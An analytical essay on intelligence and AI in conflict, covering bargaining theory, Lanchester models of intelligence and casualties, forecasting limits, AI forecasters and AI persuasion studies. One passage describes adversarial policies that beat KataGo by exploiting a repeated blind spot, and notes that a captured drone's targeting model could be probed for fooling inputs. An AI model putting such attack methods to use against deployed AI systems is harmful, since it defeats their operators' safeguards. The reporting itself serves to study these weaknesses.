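Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. State A normally has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, so it would accept any offer of at least 50. But if A has broken B's codes, its chance rises to 90 percent, and it will reject any offer below 80 and fight. B thinks there is a 30 percent chance that A has broken them. Offering 80 would guarantee peace but leave B with only 20. Offering 50 would leave B with 50 if A accepts and, on average, nothing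 if A fights, which averages to 35. So B offers 50, and there is a 30 percent chance of war. If B knew whether A had broken its codes, it would offer 80 if A had and 50 if not, which would avoid war and leave B with 41 on average.

State A could prevent the war by proving that it had read B's messages, but B would then change its codes and A would lose its advantage. A state often cannot reveal what it knows about an opponent without losing the source, whereas it can parade its tanks without weakening them. War should be less likely when both sides know more about the balance of power, but a secret advantage in information may make it more likely, because the opponent doesn't know that it should concede more.

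Fearon also argued that states may fight, even with full information, when they can't trust each other to keep an agreement. A state that expects its lead in information to fade may prefer to fight before it loses that lead. The pressure to fight early is most dangerous when the targets are nuclear weapons.

### Lanchester's square law

To estimate how many soldiers a given amount of information can replace, analysts use equations that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1916. Let G be the number of government soldiers still fighting and I the number of insurgents. Each insurgent kills soldiers at a rate α, and each soldier kills insurgents at a rate γ. If everyone can see live targets and aim at them, then

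dG/dt = −αI

dI/dt = −γG

Each side loses people in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves γG dG = αI dI. Integrating this shows that

γG² − αI²

stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, then only the insurgents can be reduced to zero, and the government wins. This is Lanchester's square law: a side's fighting strength is its kill rate multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers count twice because a larger force does more damage and also takes longer to destroy.

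*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) describes a red force with twice as many units as a green force whose units are each three times as effective. Red's strength is 4 to green's 3, so red wins with half its units left. But if green can fight red's two halves one after the other, green wins both battles and keeps nearly 60 percent of its force.

Information can help a commander find an enemy's units while they are apart. If both sides have equally good units, and a force can fight N equal parts of its enemy one at a time, it can beat an enemy up to √N times its own size. To beat an enemy twice its size, it must catch that enemy in four equal parts. This works only if the parts don't join up in time.

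### Firing at an enemy you cannot see

The square law assumes that both sides can see each other. *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (Deitchman, 1962) drops this assumption for one side. Guerrillas in an ambush can aim at soldiers in the open, but the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. As guerrillas die, fewer remain in the area and each shot is less likely to hit one. Deitchman showed that guerrillas can use ambushes to beat soldiers who have greater numbers and better weapons.

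In the mildest version, the soldiers know every position the guerrillas held at the start but can't tell which ones still contain a live guerrilla. *Targeting, Deployment, and Loss-Tolerance in Lanchester Engagements* (Atkinson, Kress and MacKay, 2021) shows that this has the same effect on who wins as halving the soldiers' kill rate. To make up for it, they need either to double the rate or to bring 41 percent more soldiers. Assessing damage is the last step of the kill chain, and a force that is bad at it has this disadvantage even if it is good at everything else.

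Soldiers who fire without seeing their targets also struggle to eliminate an entire enemy force. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) points out that in Deitchman's model the number of guerrillas approaches zero but never reaches it, because the last few are so hard to hit.

The 2006 war in Lebanon was close to this situation. According to *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* (Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman, 2009), Israeli troops outnumbered Hezbollah by almost ten to one and had the weapons to destroy its positions in the villages of southern Lebanon, but could not find most of those positions. The troops inflicted heavy losses but failed to capture the villages, and missiles kept landing on northern Israel.

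### How many soldiers does intelligence replace?

Most forces are somewhere between perfect sight and blindness. Moshe Kress and Roberto Szechtman represented this in *Why Defeating Insurgencies Is Hard* (2009) by combining the two kinds of fire:

dG/dt = −αI

dI/dt = −γG[µ + (1 − µ)I/P]

P is the population among whom the insurgents hide. The intelligence level, µ, is the fraction of reports that correctly locate an insurgent, from 0 to 1. Soldiers who act on a correct report hit an insurgent. The remaining share of their fire, 1 − µ, falls at random on the population and hits an insurgent with probability I/P. At µ = 1 the equations reduce to the square law, and at µ = 0 they are a version of Deitchman's model.

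The same steps as before give the number of soldiers the government needs. Kaplan and colleagues derived the general formula. If I₀ is the initial number of insurgents and G₀ the initial number of soldiers, the government wins when

G₀² > (2α/γ) × ∫ u / [µ + (1 − µ)u/P] du, with u running from 0 to I₀.

The integral adds up the difficulty of killing each insurgent, from the last (u near 0) to the first (u = I₀). Suppose 100 insurgents hide in a town of 10,000 people, and soldiers and insurgents are equally deadly when they can aim (α = γ). The formula then gives the following results. The last column shows how many soldiers a force of 1,500 would lose before winning, which it does in every row.

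| Intelligence level µ | Soldiers needed to win | Soldiers saved compared with the row above | Losses of a force of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,414 | – | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 785 | 629 | 222 |
| 0.1 | 307 | 478 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 166 | 7 |
| 1 | 100 | 41 | 3 |

The first small amount of intelligence saves the most soldiers. Raising µ, the share of reports that are right, from 0 to 0.01 saves 629 soldiers, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 saves only 41. At first, a random shot has a 1 percent chance of hitting an insurgent, so getting even 1 percent of reports right nearly doubles the accuracy of the government's fire. Those correct reports also stop accuracy from falling towards zero as the insurgents become rarer.

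At higher levels of intelligence (µ), an army needs roughly 100/√µ soldiers. Under the square law, an army's strength is its kill rate times the square of its size, and better intelligence acts like a higher kill rate. An army that locates four times as many of its targets can therefore win with about half as many soldiers.

Even with perfect intelligence (µ = 1), the government still needs 100 soldiers for 100 insurgents. Better weapons reduce this number, though never to zero. If each soldier were ten times as deadly, about 32 would be enough. Similar arithmetic applies to the choice between many cheap drones and a few good ones. Military Strategy Magazine quotes a line saying that it is possible, though dangerous and expensive, to win a war without intelligence, but impossible to win one with excellent intelligence and no army.

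The table is also consistent with the two-site game. A government with fewer than 100 soldiers loses at every level of intelligence, and one with more than 1,414 wins at every level, so intelligence decides who wins only between those numbers. Above 1,414, it can still save a great many lives, as the last column shows.

A battle can also be winnable but not worth fighting. Kaplan and colleagues consider 100 insurgents in a town who will kill 50 civilians if the army leaves them alone. With perfect intelligence, slightly more than 100 soldiers would defeat the insurgents, but most of those soldiers would die. The army needs more than 125 soldiers to lose fewer lives than it saves.

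Insurgents can choose where to fight, and spreading out helps them if the government has no intelligence on them. The force needed to defeat them in a town then grows only with the square root of their number there. If the 100 insurgents spread evenly over four towns of 10,000 people, the government needs 707 soldiers for each town. To attack all four at once, it needs 2,828, twice as many as if the insurgents were all in one town. Spreading out doesn't help against a government with perfect intelligence, which needs 25 soldiers in each town, still 100 in total. Kaplan and colleagues find that insurgents do best to spread out when the government's intelligence is imperfect and to concentrate when it is perfect.

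In a model by Atkinson and colleagues, the side that is already stronger benefits when both sides can see better. The model compares two forces with equal numbers of units, where the first can bring only a quarter of its units into action at a time and the second can bring half. When both can see perfectly, the first force needs a kill rate 1.7 times as high as the second's to hold its own. When neither can tell live targets from dead ones, it needs a rate only 1.2 times as high. The fog of war protects weak forces, so the weaker side may be worse off if AI gives both sides a clearer picture.

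### Civilians and recruits

Fire that misses the insurgents can hit civilians. Kress and MacKay (2025), in *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, study a war in which the army is so strong that its own losses hardly matter. Their β, the fraction of fire that the army accurately aims at militants, plays the same role as µ. The ratio of civilian to militant deaths depends on β and on the makeup of the population. Heavier fire brings the war to that ratio sooner but does not change it.

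When militants are a small part of the population, the share of civilians who die before the last militant does is about (1 − β)/β times the militants' initial share of the population, where β is the intelligence level. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of them militants, the exact formula gives 99 civilian deaths at β = 0.5, about 860 at 0.1 and more than 6,200 at 0.01. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 saves far fewer soldiers than raising it from 0 to 0.01, but it saves about 760 civilians in this town.

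Kress and MacKay apply the model cautiously to Gaza. When militants are a small part of the population, β is close to their share of all deaths. Palestinian sources counted about 44,800 deaths by mid-December 2024, and Israel claimed in August 2024 to have killed 17,000 militants, which would make militants 38 percent of the dead. Kress and MacKay set β at about one third and warn that the true value may be lower. If Israel had killed half as many militants as it claimed, β would be about 0.19.

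When one third of fire is aimed, they estimate that each extra percentage point of aimed fire would reduce civilian deaths by about 4.5 percent. The model predicts about two civilian deaths per militant at that level, and their formula reduces this by 0.09, or nine civilians for every hundred militants. Their conclusion also mentions up to nine fewer civilian casualties for every militant, which must be a slip.

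β reflects the rules of engagement as well as the quality of intelligence, so it can be low even when the intelligence is good. An army may know exactly which flat a militant lives in and still kill his family and neighbours when it bombs the building.

Civilian deaths may also bring the insurgents new recruits, and Kress and Szechtman add this to their equations. In the simplest case, summarised in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare* (Kress, 2020), every civilian death produces a fixed number of recruits, θ. When few insurgents are left, almost all the random fire hits civilians, so each unit of fire kills µ insurgents and creates θ(1 − µ) new ones. The insurgency can disappear only if the fire kills more insurgents than it creates, which requires µ to be greater than θ/(1 + θ).

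If ten civilian deaths produce one recruit, the government must get more than 9 percent of its reports right. At 5 percent, an insurgency of 100 in the town of 10,000 would grow to about 430 before deaths and recruitment balanced. Sending more soldiers would not change that number, because they would increase insurgent deaths and recruitment in the same proportion. The government would also need enough reinforcements to replace its own losses, or it would lose.

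So far µ has been constant, but an insurgency leaves fewer traces as it shrinks, so intelligence about it is likely to get worse. Suppose, for illustration, that µ equals I/(I + 100). The government then gets half its reports right when there are 100 insurgents but only about 9 percent right when there are 10. With one recruit per ten civilian deaths, it could reduce the insurgency from 100 only to about 10. Below that, its fire would be so inaccurate that recruits would arrive faster than insurgents died.

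Kress and Szechtman proved more generally that if intelligence declines as the insurgency shrinks, the government can contain the insurgency at a low level but never eradicate it by force. They described their model as a best case because its assumptions favour the government.

However, the proof also assumes that soldiers keep firing at the same rate even when they have almost no idea where the insurgents are, which does not favour the government. A government that held its fire until it had a good report, or that arrested suspects instead of shooting at them, would create fewer recruits. The proof that indiscriminate force cannot eradicate an insurgency does not rule out ending one by other means.

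The result also depends on how civilians respond. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) argues that insurgent recruitment need not rise steadily with civilian harm. Harm may have no effect until it passes a threshold, and recruitment may level off when the insurgents run out of people to recruit or resources to equip them. Under extreme brutality, recruitment may even fall because the population becomes too frightened or too scattered to help. The paper cites Guatemala and El Salvador as cases where brutality cut insurgents off from the population.

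If a government's fire creates recruits only above some threshold, the proof that it cannot eradicate the insurgency no longer applies when it stays below that threshold. Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki find that, above the threshold, increasing firepower can sometimes make a government lose a war it would otherwise have won. The model does not predict which of these patterns a real population will follow.

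### Bits or shots?

An army with a limited budget must choose between information and firepower. Kress and Niall MacKay analysed this choice in *Bits or shots in combat?* (2014). In their model, as in Kress and Szechtman's, the insurgents hide in a larger population.

Kress's later review gives numbers for a special case in which random fire falls only on the positions the insurgents held at the start, not on a whole town, so even an army with no intelligence does fairly well. In this case, an army with an intelligence level of 0.1 needs a kill rate about 65 percent higher to do as well as an army with perfect intelligence. At 0.5 it needs less than 25 percent more, and at 0.8 less than 8 percent more. Kress concludes that a small increase in the kill rate is generally worth more than the same proportional increase in information, so whether to buy information or firepower depends on their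 relative cost.

Atkinson and colleagues make a similar comparison for the same special case. They find that adding 1% more soldiers helps more than raising intelligence by one percentage point once the intelligence level is above 0.03. Raising the kill rate by 1% also helps more than that gain in intelligence once the level is above 0.15. On these figures, an army should invest in information only if it starts with very little.

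But the thresholds depend heavily on how well the enemy can hide. With 100 insurgents in a town of 10,000, the formula behind the table implies that an extra percentage point of intelligence helps more than one percent more soldiers until the army locates about half its targets. It helps more than a one percent higher kill rate at practically every level of intelligence. So the army should usually buy guns to fight an enemy in known trenches, but buy information first to fight one hidden in a city, which fits the Israeli army's difficulties in Lebanon.

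Kress's proportional comparison still holds in the town, but barely. Doubling the intelligence level from 0.5 to 1 has almost the same effect as doubling the kill rate, and either is about as good as having 41 percent more soldiers. Doubling the number of soldiers is better than either.

In the models, a government buys intelligence and soldiers separately, but soldiers also collect information by patrolling streets, questioning prisoners and protecting informants. Kress notes that the intelligence level probably rises with the size of both the government's force and the insurgency. A government that buys sensors and sends its troops home may therefore lose some of the intelligence it was counting on.

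### What the models leave out

These equations treat a battle as a uniform mass of people shooting at one another until one side is gone. In a real battle, terrain may prevent much of a force from fighting. At Ein-A-Tinna in Lebanon in 1982, 30 Israeli tanks met 6 Syrian ones, but the ground forced the Israelis into a single column, so only one of their tanks could fight at a time, and the Syrians won. Knowing more about the Syrian tanks would not have put more Israeli tanks at the front, although the commander might have avoided the road with better information about it.

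Armies also usually give up long before the last soldier dies. Atkinson and colleagues model an attacker that can deploy only a third of its force at a time, cannot assess the damage it does, and withdraws after losing three quarters of its soldiers. To match the defender, it needs a kill rate about four times as high or twice as many soldiers. Knowing how many losses an opponent will tolerate may therefore help a defender more than knowing where every tank is, but the models provide no way of finding out the opponent's limit.

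The intelligence level is an average over all reports, so a wrong report about an unimportant house lowers it as much as one about the insurgents' main base. The enemy in these equations also never plants false reports.

The models also do not fit the historical record well. MacKay reports that attempts to fit Lanchester's equations to the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes had only limited success. Researchers who estimated the exponents from the data have found very different values for different battles, and MacKay concludes that such models are of little use for predicting a particular battle. Schaffer (1968), in *Lanchester Models of Guerrilla Engagements*, acknowledged that his own equations could not predict the outcome of an insurgency, though he thought they could help to check whether claims about casualties were credible.

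The poor fit matters because the exponent determines how many soldiers information can replace. Under the square law, doubling the share of fire that hits real targets has the same effect as having about 1.4 times as many soldiers. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which MacKay cites, implies an exponent of about 0.7 instead of 2. If that is right, and accuracy still acts like a higher kill rate, the same improvement is equivalent to having about 2.7 times as many soldiers. The table could then seriously understate the value of good intelligence, at least for armies that already have some. Even with a lower exponent, however, a force can be too small to win with perfect information.

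## Can data on an opponent reveal what it will do next?

Intelligence analysts distinguish secrets, which are facts that exist and could be discovered, from mysteries, which are outcomes nobody knows because they are still undecided. The location of a missile launcher is a secret that a drone can find, but whether the launcher will fire is a mystery if nobody has decided whether to give the order. The third premise, that the holder's knowledge extends to intentions, therefore depends on how much of the opponent's next move is a secret and how much is still a mystery.

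The Butler Review, a 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, distinguished secrets from mysteries in a passage quoted by geopolitic.ro (2024). It counted an enemy's intentions as knowable secrets, like its order of battle (the list of its units). A plan leaves traces in documents, orders and conversations. The review classed a leader's true beliefs and future reactions as mysteries, which it said intelligence cannot turn into secrets. Beliefs are a debatable example, because the leader already holds them and may confide them to someone who talks. But even he may not know how he would react to an attack that hasn't happened.

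Governments want forecasts anyway. *Beacon and Warning* (2018) recounts how the CIA recruited Sherman Kent in 1950 for a new office meant to anticipate Cold War events. In September 1962 the office judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev had already decided to do so, so the office was wrong about a secret, and photographs from a spy plane corrected the error a month later. But the photographs could not show President Kennedy how Khrushchev would respond to a naval blockade. An actor can also obtain an enemy's plan and misjudge whether the enemy will carry it out, as Israel did before 7 October 2023.

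*Limits of Prediction*, an article in the CIA's journal, cites the Duke of Wellington's remark that the business of war is to guess what is on the other side of the hill. It argues that drones have mostly solved that problem for soldiers, but that people who try to predict the future do little better on average than chance or simple actuarial models. When a decision is still a mystery, the best anyone can do is estimate its probability, usually from what the opponent has done before.

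### What past behaviour is worth

Rock-paper-scissors shows when past behaviour helps. Suppose the winner of each round takes a point from the loser, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Someone who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round.

A player can notice this habit with little data. After about 32 rounds, the opponent will typically have played rock about two standard deviations more often than expected from someone who plays all three moves equally, which is enough to be suspicious. Another million rounds would make the estimate more precise but would not raise the gain above 0.25, because the opponent's habit sets the limit. Against an opponent who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability, every strategy earns zero on average,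 however much data the player has.

Using the data also creates a risk, because the player who always plays paper is predictable, and an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every round. If q is the chance that the opponent has switched to scissors in a given round, always playing paper earns 0.25(1 − q) − q on average, which is negative once q is above 20 percent. Mixing evenly among rock, paper and scissors would guarantee an average of zero, but a player gives up that guarantee while exploiting the opponent's habit.

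### Poker and Go

In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without a large file on each opponent. It had learned its strategy by playing against copies of itself, whereas professionals study their opponents' habits. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which built Pluribus with Facebook, one experiment involved 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million. They played the program five at a time over 10,000 hands.

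Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, explain that Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents. They give two reasons. First, a player who departs from a balanced strategy to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable in turn, since the opponent can change strategy at any moment. Second, existing methods for learning an opponent's weaknesses needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average. No such guarantee exists with six players, so the evidence that the approach works there is Pluribus's performance.

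The program was fixed, but its moves were unpredictable because it chose among them at random with set probabilities. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by contrast had a weakness that it repeated. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attacking programs by having them play against KataGo. The attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. They won by setting up positions in which KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. In the most famous of these, KataGo built a ring of stones and failed to protect it. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help, and the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against.

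KataGo's developer then trained the program on examples of the attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65 percent of its games against a defended version from December 2023. After the developer added more examples, another attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions before each move. The defences reduced the attackers' success and seem to have narrowed the range of attacks that work, but they did not remove the weakness.

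These results support a limited version of the claim about information. Knowledge of a fixed opponent can be decisive, enabling a weak player to beat a very strong one almost every time. It loses value if the opponent randomises, and it goes out of date if the opponent learns, although the Go attackers kept winning most games because they could learn too. They could also practise as often as they liked against a copy of their opponent, which armies can seldom do with human commanders.

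An army that relies on software may give its enemy a copy to study. If every drone in a fleet runs the same targeting model, an enemy that captures one can search for inputs that fool the model, and those inputs should work on the whole fleet until the next update. AI may therefore make some opponents more predictable, by replacing people whose decisions vary with programs that all make the same mistake.

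### Could more data have predicted 4,242 childhoods?

People are harder to copy than software, but a government or a company may hold years of records on them. The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well such records predict what happens to individuals. The organisers gave teams of researchers data from the earlier years of a long-running study of 4,242 children and their families in American cities. They asked the teams to predict six later outcomes: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, and whether the household would experience eviction, a layoff or job training. The organisers then scored the predictions against outcomes they had withheld.

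*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports that 160 teams built models, but even the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the error depended strongly on the family, so different methods tended to fail on the same families. Princeton sociologist Matt Salganik said in VentureBeat's *AI is bad at predicting GPA, grit, eviction, job training, layoffs* that "machine learning isn't magic" and that other factors were clearly at play in the life course.

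Whether more data would have helped is disputed. Data on more families might have, since a few thousand is a small sample for machine learning. A tax authority or a social network has records on millions of people, which might reveal patterns too faint to detect in 4,242 cases. More facts about each family might also have helped. If a neighbour helped a struggling child with homework and the questionnaires didn't cover neighbours, every team would have missed it, whatever its method.

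Both explanations fit the teams' failure on the same families, but a third fits equally well. Some of the events that decided a child's grades, such as a parent's illness, may not have been foreseeable from anything that existed when the researchers collected their data. The contest can't separate missing secrets from mysteries, because all the teams worked from the same records. But it shows that a rich file on somebody, even when 160 competing teams analyse it, can improve predictions surprisingly little over a few basic facts.

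Predicting an opponent is in some ways harder than predicting what will happen to the families. They had no reason to mislead the researchers, whereas people who know that a government is watching them may hide what they think. A model can also learn about evictions from many other households, but it has only one Xi Jinping to learn from. But a state's opponents often have to prepare before they act, by moving fuel, calling up reservists or raising money, and those preparations are secrets that sensors can find. The families' layoffs and evictions may have left fewer signs so far in advance.

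### AI forecasters

The questions in forecasting tournaments are closer to what a government wants to know, since they cover elections, conflicts and policy. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data-centre development and how much Brent crude would cost. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months.

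Metaculus also compares ten of its professional forecasters with the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer of 2026, so the best forecasters keep some edge, but it has quickly become small.

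The most quoted result comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Some of the benchmark's questions cover political violence, using data from ACLED, a database of armed conflict. But these are template questions about a data series, and extrapolating a series is easier than predicting a government's choice to start a war.

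Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the matter, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, that the forecasters worked largely alone and that few of the questions were about novel geopolitical events. The institute concedes that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also points out that one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. A system that repeats the market price can score well, but it gives its owner no advantage over an opponent who can see the same price.

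Most of the AI's strength comes from research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. An intelligence service could also give such an agent intercepts, but the published tournaments don't show how much that would improve its forecasts.

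Good forecasting from public sources is cheap. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan hobbyist, won the Metaculus Cup with a bot that took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars to build, beating four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the forecasting firm Mantic has already worked for the British government. One of Preseen's founders told the newspaper he worried that Russia or China might have better systems. But if a hobbyist can win, a large state's rivals should be able to obtain a similar system, and each side will then forecast the other's actions.

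A commander usually needs to forecast how an opponent will react to his own moves. "If we move a division to the border, will they attack?" matters more to him than "Will they attack by June?", and the Butler Review called that kind of reaction a mystery. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems still trail top superforecasters.

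A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a commander who wants to know what a move would cause. Suppose a state moves divisions to the border mostly when it already fears an attack. Attacks will then follow such moves more often than not, so a forecaster will rightly give a high probability of attack after the next one, even though the moves may have deterred some attacks and provoked none. In principle, a model could isolate the effect of a move by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing those that differ only in the move. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has yet measured how well it works.

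Forecasters also do best when the future resembles the past. They start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little. Astral Codex Ten notes that this method has led both human and AI forecasters to underestimate progress in AI every year. A planner who wants to surprise an enemy has good reason to choose something without a precedent. An opponent who learns what a forecaster expects can also do something else, whereas a tournament bot's prediction of the price of oil does not change that price.

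### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

An actor that cannot predict a decision may try to influence it, and people often assume that more data on the target also gives the actor more influence. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 76,977 people in Britain in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Each person talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue and rated their agreement with statements about it on a 100-point scale. Some of the models received personal data, which the researchers used in three ways, including training a model to choose the reply that would most persuade a person with that profile.

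| Change to the AI | Extra change in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data on the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open-source models) | 2.32 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, compared with an earlier one | 3.50 |

A conversation with the basic prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points, and personal data added only about a twentieth of that. No way of using the data added more than one point.

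However, the personal data consisted only of the person's initial opinion, a short explanation of it and, in two of the three methods, nine facts such as age and party. A state that has read somebody's messages for ten years knows far more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that findings on personalisation conflict, because Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that AI messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. The British experiments make it unlikely that a basic profile gives much power over people's opinions, but they don't rule out that a detailed one might.

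AI can be very persuasive without such a profile. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models compete with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and canvassers raised them by about 7.

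The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could give about the subject, rather than from private data on the listener. Any actor with the same model can produce that much information. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones did.

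The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a second survey five to ten months later. The participants were volunteers, paid to take part in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and an enemy general is unlikely to agree to that. Both sets of experiments also assigned people to conversations at random, so they tested how to persuade a given person. Data on an opponent may be more useful for choosing whom to approach, which the experiments didn't test. A file that shows which clerk in a defence ministry is in debt could be very useful to a spy, even if it doesn't help the spy persuade the clerk.

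### Would a stronger model find more in the same data?

One reply to this evidence is that future models will find more in existing data than it suggests. Rock-paper-scissors shows how that could happen. Suppose an opponent never plays the same move twice in a row and otherwise chooses at random. In the long run, it plays each move a third of the time, so a program that only counts moves finds nothing to exploit. A program that tracks the order of the moves can predict that paper or scissors will follow rock. It then plays scissors, which beats paper and draws with scissors, and earns an average of 0.5 points a round from the same record.

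Forecasting offers some support for this reply. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by Metaculus, found that in the first four quarters of its tournaments, the choice of model made the biggest difference to a bot's score. Simple bots built on the newest models reached the top five. All the bots could search the same internet, so the stronger models were making better use of it.

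There is also some evidence against it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026 and reports that the information the models added beyond the market price stayed near zero and did not increase with their scale. If so, much of the apparent progress could come from copying the market better. But one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, which nobody could do by repeating its prices. He is an exceptional case among a great many traders, so luck may explain part of his success, and neither piece of evidence is conclusive.

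A direct test would be to repeat the Fragile Families Challenge with the same data and 2026 models, provided those models had not been trained on the outcomes. If they did much better on the families whose outcomes all 160 teams failed to predict, that would mean the data contained useful information that the older methods missed. If they did no better, that would mean the missing information was either outside the data or did not exist yet.

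Researchers could use replayable games to tell those two possibilities apart. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts, because a researcher can load a saved game, change one thing and play it again. The same method could measure how unpredictable a player is. If an AI player attacks its neighbour in 60 out of 100 replays from the same saved position, no one forecasting from that position can expect to be right much more than 60 percent of the time, whatever data they have. Researchers could then test whether stronger models get closer to that limit, and how their accuracy changes when the player can read their forecasts.

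Researchers can't replay a real government's decisions under different conditions. To learn whether secret data improves predictions, an intelligence service would have to give one copy of a model only public news, give another copy intercepted communications as well, and record both copies' forecasts of a foreign government's decisions before that government makes them. Testing the models on past decisions would be much less convincing, because a model may remember what happened, and telling it to act as if it doesn't know does not work well.

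## Can the adversary hide, deceive or adapt?

People change their behavior when they know they are being watched. The fifth premise holds only if those changes come too late or achieve too little. Strategists describe this as a contest between finders, who try to locate enemy forces, and hiders, who try to keep their own forces out of sight, though most armies have to do both at once.

### Why finders expect to win

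Generals have predicted for more than fifty years that armies would become unable to hide. In 1970 William Westmoreland, then chief of staff of the US Army, expected commanders to watch the whole battlefield around the clock and destroy anything they located, according to *At the Other Side of the Hill*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Garnier and Néron-Bancel, 2024). In 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected that it would become possible to track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth in the first quarter of the 21st century. Christian Brose, head of strategy at the weapons company Anduril, later wrote that as sensors improved there would be "nowhere to hide".

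A force can give itself away in many ways. A tank has a shape, a heat signature, a radar reflection and a sound, and its crew uses a radio. A net that hides the tank's shape from a camera does little to hide the heat of a running engine. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, call this problem Jones's lemma, after the British wartime scientist R. V. Jones. The lemma is that the more channels of information the victim has, the harder he is to deceive. The number of channels is growing, because drones are cheap and private companies sell satellite images to anyone who can pay. Ukraine made several thousand drones in 2022 and could make about two million in 2025.

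Constant coverage also works against the hider. Suppose a column of trucks has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice in any one hour. If each hour were an independent trial, its chance of escaping notice for a whole day would be only 8 percent. (The hours are not really independent, since the barn roof that hides a truck at noon still hides it at one o'clock.)

The case for a decisive advantage assumes that AI can recognise targets in all this data. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper, rates machine learning as better and much faster than people at picking out objects in a cluttered background. But it also says that AI is easy to fool, so it expects "find and fool" to be the main military use of AI in the short to medium term.

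### Geist and Blumenthal's reply

Geist and Blumenthal argue that the finders' case leaves out what AI does for the hider. They first point out that the hider knows where its own forces are and which of its tanks are plywood decoys. It can photograph its vehicles from every angle, record its own radio traffic, and build an accurate model of how its army looks from outside. The finder has only what its sensors pick up, some of which may have been planted to mislead it.

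The finder must then combine reports from many sensors to estimate the paths of many targets. Geist and Blumenthal write that existing software does this fairly well when there is little noise or clutter, but its performance drops quickly in harder conditions. Any such software also relies on assumptions, such as how fast a launcher travels or how often a radar misses one. If an assumption is wrong, the conclusion will be wrong too, even if the computer running the software is far more intelligent than a person.

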